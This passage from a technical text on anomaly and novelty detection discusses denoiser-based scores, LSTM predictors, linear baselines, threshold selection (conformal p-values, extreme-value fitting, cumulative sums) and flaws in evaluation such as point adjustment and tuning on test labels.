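Only the first term can be negative. In the two-group example with σ = 6, a denoiser trained only on the value 0 would make no error, while the normal error is 7.2, so the first term is −7.2. The second term is 1.6, which brings the total to −5.6, and the score ranks the inputs in the wrong order. Javid and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for normal data on two parallel sheets and novel data midway between them. The novel inputs have a lower average error than the normal ones when the noise is large compared with the distance between the sheets, and a higher average error when the noise is small enough.

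Both teams therefore looked for a signal besides the residual. For an ideal denoiser, σ² times its rate of change at a noisy input equals the variance of the possible originals. EigenScore estimates the largest of these variances across directions and sums them. In the two-group example with σ = 1, the variance is practically zero at 3 but 9 at the midpoint, where the original could equally well be −3 or +3. The variance therefore detects the midpoint, which the clean residual missed.

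Variance can also miss novel inputs. In the N(0, 4) example, the denoiser 0.8x has the same rate of change everywhere, so the variance is 0.8 at both x = 0 and x = 10, and only the residual shows that x = 10 is novel. This is a good reason to combine the two, as DUO does. DUO adds the reconstruction error to a measure of how strongly one of the network's internal layers responds to small changes in the input, after using normal data to put both on a common scale.

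DUO chooses the layer without novel examples by testing which one best separates normal images from rotated and flipped copies. That seems reasonable for photographs of objects, which usually have a right way up. It would make less sense for microscope images, where a rotated cell is still normal.

Javid and colleagues report the following results. The two middle columns give the AUROC when the first collection is normal and the second is novel.

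| Detector | Average AUROC, 12 pairs | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.28 |

The EigenScore average is lower than the 0.869 that Shoushtari and colleagues reported. Most of the gap comes from a single pair, with CIFAR-100 as normal and faces as novel. Shoushtari and colleagues reported 0.700 for this pair, while Javid and colleagues reported 0.427. When Shoushtari and colleagues tested different settings, the pair scored between 0.43 and 0.59, so the lower figure is probably closer to what a user should expect. DUO scored only 0.544 and DDPM-OOD 0.496, so all three detectors performed close to chance or below, even though a face looks nothing like most of the objects in CIFAR-100 to a person.

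## Prediction error in recurrent networks

An autoencoder that receives one reading at a time cannot detect a fault in the order of the readings. Suppose normal sequences alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The sequence 0, 1, 1, 0 has the same number of zeros and ones, but in a different order. A predictor trained on alternating sequences forecasts 0 after every 1, so its squared error is 1 at the third step, where a second 1 arrives, and 0 at the fourth.

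*Reservoir computing from collective dynamics of active colloidal oscillators* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a continuous signal skips ahead to a later stretch that starts with the same value and slope, so nothing looks wrong at the join. The prediction error still rises briefly, and the detector found these skips with an F-measure of 0.90.

### The LSTM gate by gate

A plain recurrent network updates its state h with a single layer:

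h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

To link an error to a reading 100 steps earlier, training multiplies 100 rates of change, one for each update of the network's state in between. If each is about 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and the weights hardly change in response to the earlier reading, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

An LSTM keeps a second set of numbers, the cell state c, and controls it with gates. Each gate is a layer of sigmoid units, so its outputs lie between 0 and 1. In the steps below, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

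1. The forget gate, f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f), sets how much of each stored number to keep.
2. The input gate, i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i), sets how much new content to add.
3. A tanh layer computes that new content, g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g), which lies between −1 and 1.
4. The new cell state is c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t.
5. The output gate, o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o), sets how much of the cell state to pass on, and the new state is h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t).

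For example, if a cell holds 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the new content is −0.5, the cell changes to 1.8 − 0.05 = 1.75. With an output gate of 0.5, the unit outputs 0.5 × tanh(1.75), or 0.47.

The forget gate is the only multiplier on the direct path from one cell state to the next. If it stays at 0.99, 37% of the original content remains after 100 steps, and the training signal shrinks by the same factor.

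Malhotra, Vig and colleagues (2015), in *Long Short Term Memory Networks for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, compared LSTM predictors with plain recurrent ones. They used a version of the F-measure that favours precision:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The LSTM had an F-score (β = 0.1) of 0.84 on data from a space shuttle valve, and the plain recurrent network had 0.71. On a year of electricity demand, the LSTM scored 0.90 and the plain network 0.69. Both signals have patterns that last for hundreds of steps. One LSTM unit in the electricity model stayed high on weekdays and low at weekends. On engine sensor data, where the team saw no long-term pattern, the LSTM scored 0.89 and the plain network 0.90.

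### Three ways to get an error

An LSTM can reconstruct each step in context by combining the input x_t with the state left by earlier steps to output x̂_t. The same reading can therefore have a low error after one history and a high error after another. Because x_t is part of the input, the network could learn to copy it, so designers narrow the hidden layer or corrupt the input, as they do with ordinary autoencoders. Marchi's denoising detector for household sounds corrupts the input.

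Some of these networks are bidirectional. One LSTM reads forwards, another reads backwards from the end, and the output at step t depends on both states. Later readings can help interpret an ambiguous one, but the backward LSTM needs those readings before it can reach step t. A detector that waits for 50 further readings raises its alarm at least 50 steps late. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Stochastic Layers for Acoustic Novelty Detection* (Nguyen, Kirsebom and colleagues, 2019) therefore lists bidirectional autoencoders as unsuitable for online use. The delay is a problem when the alarm is supposed to stop a machine, but not when someone is searching old recordings.

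In an encoder-decoder, one LSTM compresses a window of readings into its final state, and a second LSTM starts from that state and reconstructs the window. In *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection*, Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016) had the decoder reconstruct the window in reverse order, starting with the last reading. During training, the decoder received the true value of each reading after reconstructing it. In use, it received its own output instead, so an error in one output could make the next one worse. An encoder-decoder can score the newest reading immediately if the window ends there, but it then has to process a new window at every step.

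A predictor forecasts x_t from earlier readings alone, so it cannot copy x_t, and the detector can compute the error as soon as x_t arrives. The predictor can still repeat x_{t−1}, which gives low errors on any smooth signal, normal or not. Malhotra's 2015 predictor forecast several steps ahead, which makes repeating the last reading less effective and gives each reading several errors, one from each earlier time at which the network forecast it.

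### Scoring the error vectors

With several sensors or several forecasts per reading, the error is a vector e. Simply adding up its squares treats all its entries alike, although some sensors are noisier than others and some errors usually occur together. Both of Malhotra's teams therefore fitted a Gaussian distribution to the error vectors from normal sequences that they had not used to adjust the weights. Errors on the training sequences themselves would have been misleadingly small. The fit gives a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

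a = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

Suppose two errors each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The error vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared length of 2, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20. The errors normally rise and fall together, so the second vector is much more unusual. The 2015 predictor used the Gaussian's probability density at the error vector e instead of the distance, but this ranks the readings the same way.

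The 2016 encoder-decoder took the absolute value of each error before fitting the Gaussian, so a perfect reconstruction can get a higher anomaly score than an imperfect one, a problem that signed errors avoid. For example, if the signed errors follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, their absolute values average 0.80. A perfect reconstruction has an error of 0, which is below this average, and scores 1.75, while an error of 1 scores only 0.11.

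Real errors may also not be Gaussian. Thill, Däubener and colleagues (2019), in *Anomaly Detection in Electrocardiogram Readings with Stacked LSTM Networks*, found so many extreme errors that they could not fit a Gaussian well. They discarded the highest and lowest 3% of errors at each of 25 forecast distances, which removed slightly more than a fifth of the time steps. Most of those steps were presumably normal heartbeats, so a threshold taken from the tail of the fitted Gaussian could cause far too many alarms.

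Thill and colleagues' network also forecast some heartbeats with the right shape but up to ten steps (about 28 milliseconds) early or late, and a small shift in a sharp peak produces a large error. They fixed this by comparing each reading with the forecasts for neighbouring steps and keeping the smallest error. This greatly reduced the noise in the score, but it could also hide a real shift of that size, and they list shifted peaks among the possible anomalies.

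### The encoder-decoder on real machines

Malhotra et al. (2016) designed their encoder-decoder for machines that people control by hand, whose next reading may depend on a decision that no sensor records. They tested it on the power and shuttle data, an electrocardiogram (ECG), and two applications of an engine. The engine's control switched between two states in the first application, while in the second it changed often and could take any value in a range. The table gives their results, with anomalous readings counted as positive. The last column is recall divided by the false-positive rate.

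| Data | Readings per window | LSTM units | Precision | Recall | Recall ÷ false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand | 84 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 33 |
| Shuttle valve | 500 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| Engine, two-state control | 30 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| Engine, free control | 30 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.01 | ∞ |
| ECG | 208 | 45 | 1.0 | 0.005 | ∞ |

The published F-scores, from 0.65 to 0.83, are much higher than the recall because the team set β to 0.1 for power demand and 0.05 for the other datasets. The ordinary F-measure would be between 0.01 and 0.15. The low recall does not mean that the detector missed nearly every fault, because the team labelled every reading in an anomalous window as anomalous, including the ones that looked normal. For the engines, they knew only the date of a repair, so they counted the last runs before it as anomalous and the first runs after it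 as normal. The paper does not report how many faults raised at least one alarm, which a user would want to know.

These results also provide little evidence about premise 4. The team used anomalous sequences to choose both the threshold and the number of LSTM units for every dataset except the ECG, which contained a single anomaly.

In the engine tests, the team reduced the 12 sensors to their first principal component. Each window then held only 30 numbers, and the network had 40 or 90 units to store them, so the code was not a bottleneck. The reduction also discarded 28% of the variance in the first engine application and 39% in the second, along with any fault that appeared only in the discarded variance.

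The team reported that the 2015 predictor did better on the power, shuttle and two-state engine data, and that the encoder-decoder did better on the engine with free control. For that engine, they reported a precision of 0.03 and a recall of 0.07 for the predictor, and 0.96 and 0.18 for the encoder-decoder. The encoder-decoder figures differ from those in their table.

The two precisions are not comparable because precision depends on the share of anomalous readings, which differed between the tests. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the ratio in the last column times the number of anomalous readings per normal one. With the reported ratios of 7.6 for the encoder-decoder and 1.9 for the predictor, about 76% of readings must have been anomalous in the encoder-decoder's test and less than 2% in the predictor's. The ratios do not depend on this share. The encoder-decoder's ratio is still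 higher, but the difference is much smaller than between the precisions of 0.96 and 0.03.

### A fair coin

Detecting novelty by prediction error assumes that a trained predictor has low error on normal data and high error on novel data. Both assumptions can fail when normal data is unpredictable. Suppose the normal data is a sequence of fair coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. A forecast of p has an average squared error of ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is lowest at p = 0.5, so even a perfectly trained predictor has a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. A broken sensor that outputs 0.5 would match that forecast and have an error of zero.

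A network can instead output a probability for each possible next value. The score is then −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the value that occurred. If the network gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, both score log 2, or about 0.69. A value with a predicted probability of one in a million scores about 13.8.

For continuous readings, the network can output a mean m and a variance v, and the score is

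½ [log(2πv) + (x − m)²/v]

Suppose that a machine alternates between a quiet phase with variance v = 0.01 and a noisy phase with v = 1. An error of 0.5 in the quiet phase is five standard deviations, while an error of 1 in the noisy phase is only one. Squared error scores them 0.25 and 1, which wrongly ranks the ordinary error as more novel. The probability-based scores are 11.1 and 1.4, which puts them in the right order.

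*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) tested part of this idea on robots, using a recurrent model that predicts its own variance. When the researchers stopped dividing the error by that variance, detection got slightly worse with accurate position measurements and considerably worse with noisy ones. Nguyen and colleagues applied a threshold to the log-probability of sounds, arguing that ordinary recurrent states represent random variation poorly.

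Even with the correct distribution, a model can give an odd sequence an ordinary or low score. For a fair coin, 100 heads in a row are as probable as any other particular sequence of 100 flips, so every sequence scores 69. If the normal coin lands heads 90% of the time, 100 heads score 10.5 while normal sequences average 32.5, so a coin stuck on heads would look more normal than a working one. An alarm for unusually low scores would catch the stuck coin in this case, but with the fair coin the detector would need a different measure, such as the number of heads.

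An encoder-decoder receives the flips before it outputs them, but that does not help much either. To reproduce any 30 flips, its code must distinguish about a billion sequences, and a network that could do this would also reproduce 30 heads perfectly. On the engine with free control, the encoder-decoder was therefore probably detecting changes in something more regular than the operator's decisions, such as how quickly the readings changed.

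### What a novel input does to later scores

A novel input enters the recurrent state and can affect the scores of the normal inputs that follow it. Suppose the alternating sequence repeats a value once and then continues to alternate, as in 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. A predictor that uses only the previous value makes one error. A predictor that has learned to output 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps is wrong at the third step and every step after it. Both predictors have zero error on normal sequences that start with 0, so the training error does not favor either one.

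The LSTM's equations partly limit the damage. Since the input gate and the new content are both at most 1 in size, a single input can add or subtract at most 1 from a cell, however extreme the input is. It can also close the forget gate and erase what the cell held. If the forget gate then stays at 0.99, 37% of the change remains after 100 steps.

The state can also adapt to a lasting fault. If a sensor sticks at one value, a predictor may soon forecast that value, and the error drops while the sensor is still broken. In the 2015 tests, the scores did not stay abnormal throughout the anomalous stretches. Malhotra and colleagues attributed this to the many normal readings in those stretches, but adaptation could produce the same pattern.

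Researchers disagree about how much anomalies in a model's input affect its forecasts. *Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (2025) reports that forecasting errors rose when the input contained anomalies, even if the values to be forecast were normal. *The model of an anomaly detector for HiLumi LHC magnets* (2017) describes recurrent detectors for particle accelerator magnets. Their developers at first left a gap between the input and the forecast that was longer than the anomalies they wanted to detect, so that an anomaly could not distort its own forecast. They later dropped the gap because they judged that the network would, up to a point, ignore an odd reading if it had enough normal history.

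*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* provides more direct evidence from an anomaly detector for robots. The detector's model uses a learned summary of the robot's physical properties, fixed at a typical normal value. Detection became significantly worse when the model used a summary that might itself be anomalous.

A detector could also replace any suspicious reading with its own forecast before updating the state. This protects the state from a brief fault, but after a harmless permanent change, the detector might never receive the readings it needs to adapt and could keep raising alarms indefinitely. Clearing the state at regular intervals limits both problems but also erases any long-term pattern that was the reason for using an LSTM.

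### Comparisons with simpler methods

In *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026) compared OmniAnomaly, a widely used recurrent detector, with PCA. OmniAnomaly combines a probabilistic autoencoder with gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They used 38 measurements a minute from each of 28 servers, collected over about five weeks, and trained OmniAnomaly 100 times per server. They also tested a trivial score, the absolute value of the average of the standardised measurements. The table shows average F-measures. "Point-adjusted" results count a whole anomalous stretch as detected if any reading in it raises an alarm, and the "best" threshold is chosen using the test labels.

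| Threshold and counting | OmniAnomaly | PCA | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, point-adjusted | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.886 |
| Best, each reading counted | 0.312 | 0.485 | 0.414 |
| Automatic, point-adjusted | 0.746 | 0.594 | 0.567 |
| Automatic, each reading counted | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.217 |

PCA and the plain average ignore the order of the readings, yet both beat the recurrent detector when each reading was counted separately. The comparison is imperfect because OmniAnomaly rescaled the test data using the test data's own minimum and maximum, while PCA used the mean and spread of the training data. Still, if averaging 38 numbers works this well, the server data is a poor test of how much memory helps.

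Forecasting the alternating sequence requires memory, but the formula x̂_t = 1 − x_{t−1} does it perfectly without a neural network. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (Yugay, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested formulas of this kind, which forecast each reading as a weighted sum of a fixed number of earlier ones. Least squares finds the best weights in a single calculation. On six collections of single-variable series, the team ranked this method against 21 others, including both of Malhotra's detectors. The event-level ranking counts each anomalous stretch once and requires an alarm within five steps of its start.

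| Method | Average rank, point-adjusted F-measure | Average rank, event level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear forecast by least squares | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| KAN-AD, a compact neural network | 2.83 | 3.67 |
| LSTM predictor | 6.67 | 5.67 |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 11.50 | 9.17 |
| TranAD, a transformer | 14.33 | 15.17 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 18.83 | 19.17 |

Transformers compare all the positions in a window directly instead of carrying a state from step to step. The LSTM predictor easily beat the two transformers in the table and came fourth overall by either measure. But the linear forecast had a higher F-measure than the LSTM on all six collections. The difference was negligible on data from internet companies (0.942 against 0.940) and large on Yahoo's series (0.970 against 0.610). Yugay and colleagues say their method needs orders of magnitude less computation. They took the other methods' settings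 from the original papers and seem to have tuned the linear model's window to the data, which may have helped it.

They also explain why a linear forecast can do so well. If the readings come from a stationary Gaussian process, meaning that any group of them is jointly Gaussian and their statistics do not change over time, the best forecast from a fixed number of past readings is linear. An LSTM with the same history can at best match it. The linear method did best on isolated odd readings, while KAN-AD did better on stretches with an unusual shape or trend.

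Results on TSB-AD, a larger benchmark, are similar. TSB-AD's evaluation set has 350 single-variable and 180 multivariate series, according to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026). *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) reports that PCA applied to short windows performs best on the benchmark. In Yugay's tests on it, a linear forecast ranked first on isolated anomalies in single-variable series but lower on longer anomalies, and a multivariate version ranked first on the multivariate series.

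*A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports more favorable results for LSTMs. On the Numenta benchmark of streaming data, an LSTM scored 0.688 and a transformer called Informer scored 0.683. The LSTM did significantly better than two classical forecasting methods, Holt-Winters and SARIMA. The study still recommends the classical methods for regular server measurements, where they detected anomalies about as well with a sixtieth of the computation.

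Recurrent networks should have an advantage where the normal pattern is nonlinear. Suppose that every third bit in a sequence is 1 if the two coin flips before it differ and 0 if they match. No bit is correlated with any earlier one, so the best linear forecast is always 0.5. A recurrent network that tracks its position in the sequence can forecast every third bit exactly and would detect a wrong one immediately. Yugay and colleagues call for benchmarks with richer patterns over time, where deep networks could show such an advantage.

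For most series like those in current benchmarks, an LSTM is not worth the extra computation. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that surveys have found no detector that suits every kind of series, so a linear forecast will not always be enough. But the linear forecast is quick enough to try first, and an LSTM is worth training only if it detects faults that the linear forecast misses.

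## Choosing a threshold and testing a detector

A linear forecast and an LSTM both output scores, so an engineer has to choose a threshold for either one. Using only normal data, the engineer can at best control false alarms, not missed novelties, although Premise 4 of the argument is that normal data are enough to choose the threshold.

The scores used to set the threshold should come from normal examples held out of training. *FourStat* (2026) describes a common practice of using the training scores instead, which tends to put the threshold too low.

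### Percentiles, maxima and conformal p-values

Suppose an engineer has 999 held-out scores and accepts alarms on 1% of normal inputs. The percentile rule sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the tenth highest. The maximum rule sets it at the highest, which a new normal score should exceed about once in 1,000 inputs. One faulty recording among the 999 can set the maximum, but it moves the percentile threshold by only one place in the ranking.

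Conformal p-values give both rules a guarantee. The detector compares each new score with n held-out scores, called calibration scores, and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 5/1000, or 0.005. Raising an alarm when p ≤ 0.01 is the same as using the percentile rule above, and raising one when p ≤ 0.001 is the same as using the maximum rule.

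The guarantee assumes that calibration and test data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally probable. A new normal score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the network, though a poor network misses more novel inputs. *ConfHit* (2026) notes, however, that training must be independent of the calibration data.

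Monitoring data often violate exchangeability. If a motor carries a heavier load after calibration, all its scores may rise although nothing is wrong. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart also resemble each other, so an hour of them provides much less information than the same number of independent readings. One solution is to calibrate on whole hours. An engineer with 99 normal hours can take the highest score from each and raise an alarm only when a new score exceeds all 99. If the hours are exchangeable, a new normal hour has at most a 1% chance of containing a false alarm, however strongly the scores within it depend on each other.

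Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 independent scores and a target of 1%, 95% of calibration sets give a true false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With the maximum rule, one set in twenty gives a rate above 0.3%, three times the intended 0.1%. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values that are valid, with high probability, for the particular calibration set an engineer has, but the detector may then catch fewer novel inputs.

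They also show that combining many p-values to test whether a batch contains any novelty can produce too many false alarms. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine them, assumes that the p-values are independent, but these all depend on the same calibration scores. For large samples, when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time.

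### Extrapolating from the highest scores

With n calibration scores, a conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a false-positive rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 scores. Extreme-value fitting can be used to estimate thresholds for such low rates from fewer scores, by extrapolating from the highest ones. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) apply it to streaming data in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*.

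1. Collect about 1,000 calibration scores and choose q, the acceptable probability that a normal score raises an alarm.
2. Set an initial threshold t at the 98th percentile, which leaves about 20 scores above it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those scores exceed t. Its scale σ reflects the size of the excesses, and its shape γ reflects how slowly very large ones become rare.
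4. Set the alarm threshold at z = t + (σ/γ)[(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1], where N is the number of scores above t.

With n = 1,000, N = 20, t = 2, σ = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and q = 0.0001, the threshold is 5.5, but an estimate of γ from 20 excesses has a standard error of about 0.25. If γ were 0, the threshold would be 4.6, and if it were 0.3, it would be 8.5. The formula gives a threshold for any q, but 20 scores provide little information about events that happen once in 10,000.

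Siffer and colleagues reduce this problem by refitting the distribution whenever a new score falls between t and z. For data that drift, they first subtract a moving average of recent values, leaving out any that raised an alarm, so a harmless permanent jump could keep the alarm on indefinitely. Their method also keeps every past peak. In a test on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the upper threshold stayed high after upward peaks had stopped. They suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

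Some uses of the method involve little extrapolation. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also starts at the 98th percentile but aims for a tail probability of 1%. About half of the excesses already lie beyond the resulting threshold, so an ordinary percentile would work nearly as well. The paper also limits changes in the threshold to 5% per window and fixes all settings in advance without using labels.

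### A multiple of the median

A threshold can also be computed from the recording being tested. Marchi, Vesperini and colleagues (2015), in *A Novel Approach for Automatic Acoustic Novelty Detection Using a Denoising Autoencoder*, divided household sound into 30-second sequences with an error every 10 milliseconds. Their threshold for each sequence was the median error multiplied by a number β between 1 and 2. If background noise doubles every error, the threshold doubles too, so this rule can work under some domain shifts where a fixed threshold would fail. With β = 1, though, half the steps in an entirely normal sequence would exceed the threshold.

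The rule assumes that most of the sequence is normal. Suppose that normal steps have an error of 1, novel steps have an error of 3, and β is 1.5. If 40% of the steps are novel, the median is 1 and the threshold is 1.5, so the detector catches every novel step. If 60% are novel, the median is 3 and the threshold is 4.5, so it catches none. A siren that sounds for a minute fills at least one whole sequence, and the threshold for that sequence then depends only on the siren's own errors.

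Real errors vary, so the rule starts to weaken earlier. If 40% of the steps are novel and all of them score above the normal ones, the median of the sequence is at the 83rd percentile of the normal errors. Marchi and colleagues hardly tested this problem, because novel sounds made up only 810 seconds of about 70 minutes, or 19%. An upper limit taken from held-out normal data would stop the threshold from rising too high during a long novelty, but it would bring back false alarms after a large domain shift.

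### Alarms per hour and delay

A detector that scores its input ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or 864 a day. If the machine has one fault a month, its operators will get about 26,000 false alarms for each real one. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a false-positive rate of about 1.2 in a million.

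Combining several scores before deciding can reduce false alarms, but it usually takes time. The detector can average the scores, require several high ones in a row, or keep a cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − k)

Here s_t is the new score and k is an allowance slightly above the average normal score. Ordinary scores keep the sum near zero, and a lasting rise in the scores makes it grow until it passes a limit h and triggers an alarm.

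The table compares these rules for independent Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1. The scores have a mean of 0 on normal inputs and 1 on novel ones, so the novelty is lasting but weak. The cumulative-sum figures use a standard approximation.

| Alarm rule | False alarms per hour | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One score above 3.09 | 36 | 5.5 s |
| Three in a row above 1.26 | 36 | 2.5 s |
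| Average of ten, taken once a second, above 0.74 | 36 | 1.4 s |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 38 | 1.0 s |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 10 | 0.25 | 2.0 s |

Doubling h reduces false alarms from 38 an hour to one every four hours but delays detection by another second. For a weak, lasting novelty, all the combined rules outperform the single-score threshold.

A brief, strong novelty reverses this. If a click raises a single score by 5, the single-score threshold catches it 97% of the time, the ten-score average catches it 23% of the time, and the three-in-a-row rule almost never does. Averaging can also miss a brief novelty in the machine-sound task of the DCASE challenge, a yearly competition in analysing sound. The simpler of the task's two baselines averages the reconstruction error over a whole clip of 6 to 16 seconds (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026, *Description and Discussion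 on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*).

The calculations also rely heavily on the scores being independent. *Data-Driven Threshold Machine* (2016) points out that scores from overlapping windows are correlated because they share data. Suppose that 1% of normal scores exceed a threshold and the detector raises an alarm after three in a row. With independent scores, a false alarm would occur about every 28 hours. If half of all high scores were followed by another high score, there would be 45 false alarms an hour. An engineer should therefore count false alarms on long normal recordings instead of multiplying probabilities.

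### Tuning on the test data

An F-measure does not test premise 4 if the threshold was chosen using the test set's labels, because a working detector would not have those labels. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a critique of evaluation in time-series work, itself reports the F-measure at whichever threshold makes it highest on the test set. In the server tests by Alves and colleagues, OmniAnomaly did much worse with an automatic threshold.

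Choosing the network on the test set causes the same problem. Marchi and colleagues compared many layouts, learning rates and noise levels but describe no separate validation set, so their best results are probably somewhat optimistic. The DCASE organisers guard against this by withholding the final test labels and using different types of machine for development and evaluation. *PaAno* (2026) tunes its detectors on a part of the TSB-AD benchmark reserved for tuning. Such tuning still requires labelled anomalies, which the owner of a single new machine will not have.

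Repeating a test and reporting the best run is a less obvious kind of tuning. With one novel input among 10,000 normal ones, a detector that scores inputs at random is equally likely to get any AUROC from 0 to 1, and the best of ten runs averages 0.91. A run with that AUROC ranks about 900 normal inputs above the novel one, so any threshold that catches the novel input has a precision of at most about 0.1%.

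In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) measured this effect on 250 series with one anomaly each, by counting how often scores with no skill, such as random numbers, reached at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors. The measures in the table deal with anomalies that last for many readings. Affiliation F-measure gives credit for alarms close in time to the anomaly. VUS, the volume under the surface, averages the area under a curve over several tolerances for alarms near the anomaly's edges. VUS-ROC uses the same curve as AUROC, and VUS-PR uses the precision-recall curve.

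| Measure | Series where one unskilled run came close | Series where the best of 41 did |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F-measure | 11% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% |

Lyu recommends measures based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to report a single run or say how many they tried. Precision is less prone to the inflation because anomalies are rare in these series, typically 0.34% of readings.

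### AUROC at usable false-positive rates

AUROC gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, including ones no operator would accept. Suppose detector A scores half of the novel inputs above every normal one and ranks the rest randomly among the normal ones, so its AUROC is 0.75. Detector B scores all the novel inputs above 90% of the normal ones but below the other 10%, so its AUROC is 0.90. At a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches about half of the novel inputs and B catches none.

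*Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* (2020) defines partial AUROC over only the false-positive rates from 0 to 0.1. According to *ECHOv2* (2026), every edition of the challenge from 2020 to 2025 used this range. In practice, partial AUROC measures how often a novel clip scores higher than a normal clip drawn from the highest-scoring 10%. Detector A gets about 0.53 and detector B gets 0.

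By this formula, a random detector would score 0.05. The 2026 baselines have partial AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60 even where the ordinary AUROC is poor, so the organisers probably rescaled the values to make chance 0.5, as common software does. If so, a score of 0.60 means an average recall of about 24% over that range.

The two measures can also rank real machines differently. On one machine in the 2026 development data, the simpler baseline had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69 in the two recording conditions and a partial AUROC of 0.55. On another, the AUROCs were lower, at 0.62 and 0.60, but the partial AUROC was higher, at 0.60. Even a false-positive rate of 10% is too high for most monitoring, since with one decision per clip it would give 22 to 60 false alarms an hour, depending on the clip length.

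### Point adjustment

Many time-series papers use point adjustment, which counts every point in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that this is done because one alert during a fault may be enough for a timely response. That is often true, but one lucky hit can then count as hundreds of correct alarms, while each false alarm still counts once.

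Suppose that 10% of readings are anomalous, in segments of 300, and that a detector flags 1% of all readings at random. The probability that it flags at least one reading in a given segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, so recall after adjustment is 95%. Correctly flagged readings then make up 9.5% of the data and false alarms 0.9%, which gives a precision of 91% and an F-measure of 0.93. Without adjustment, the same detector has a precision of 10%, a recall of 1% and an F-measure of 0.02.

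*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed the effect on five standard datasets. With point adjustment, random anomaly scores had an F-measure of 0.969 on SWaT (a water-treatment plant), 0.965 on WADI (a water-distribution network), 0.931 and 0.961 on MSL and SMAP (NASA spacecraft), and 0.804 on SMD (server measurements). Without it, their F-measures were between 0.08 and 0.23. A high adjusted F-measure on these datasets is therefore very weak evidence that a detector works.

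The paper proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another version that requires an alarm within the first few steps. Where one warning per anomaly is enough, it recommends a composite F-measure, which combines the share of anomalous segments detected with the precision of the individual alarms. In the example above, these are 95% and 10%, so the F-measure is 0.18. The composite F-measure seems the better solution because it rewards a single timely warning but still reflects the low precision of the random alarms.

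*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted results, alongside the ordinary F-measure and an average over all values of K. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) strongly advises against point adjustment and recommends affiliation and VUS measures for long anomalies. Lyu's results, however, favor VUS-PR over the others unless the researcher reports a single run.

None of the VUS measures requires a threshold, so a good VUS-PR cannot show that premise 4 holds. To test that premise, a researcher has to fix the threshold using normal data, run the detector once on new recordings with long normal stretches, and report the false alarms per hour, the share of novel events detected, and the delay before each alarm.

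## Why unfamiliar inputs are sometimes reconstructed well

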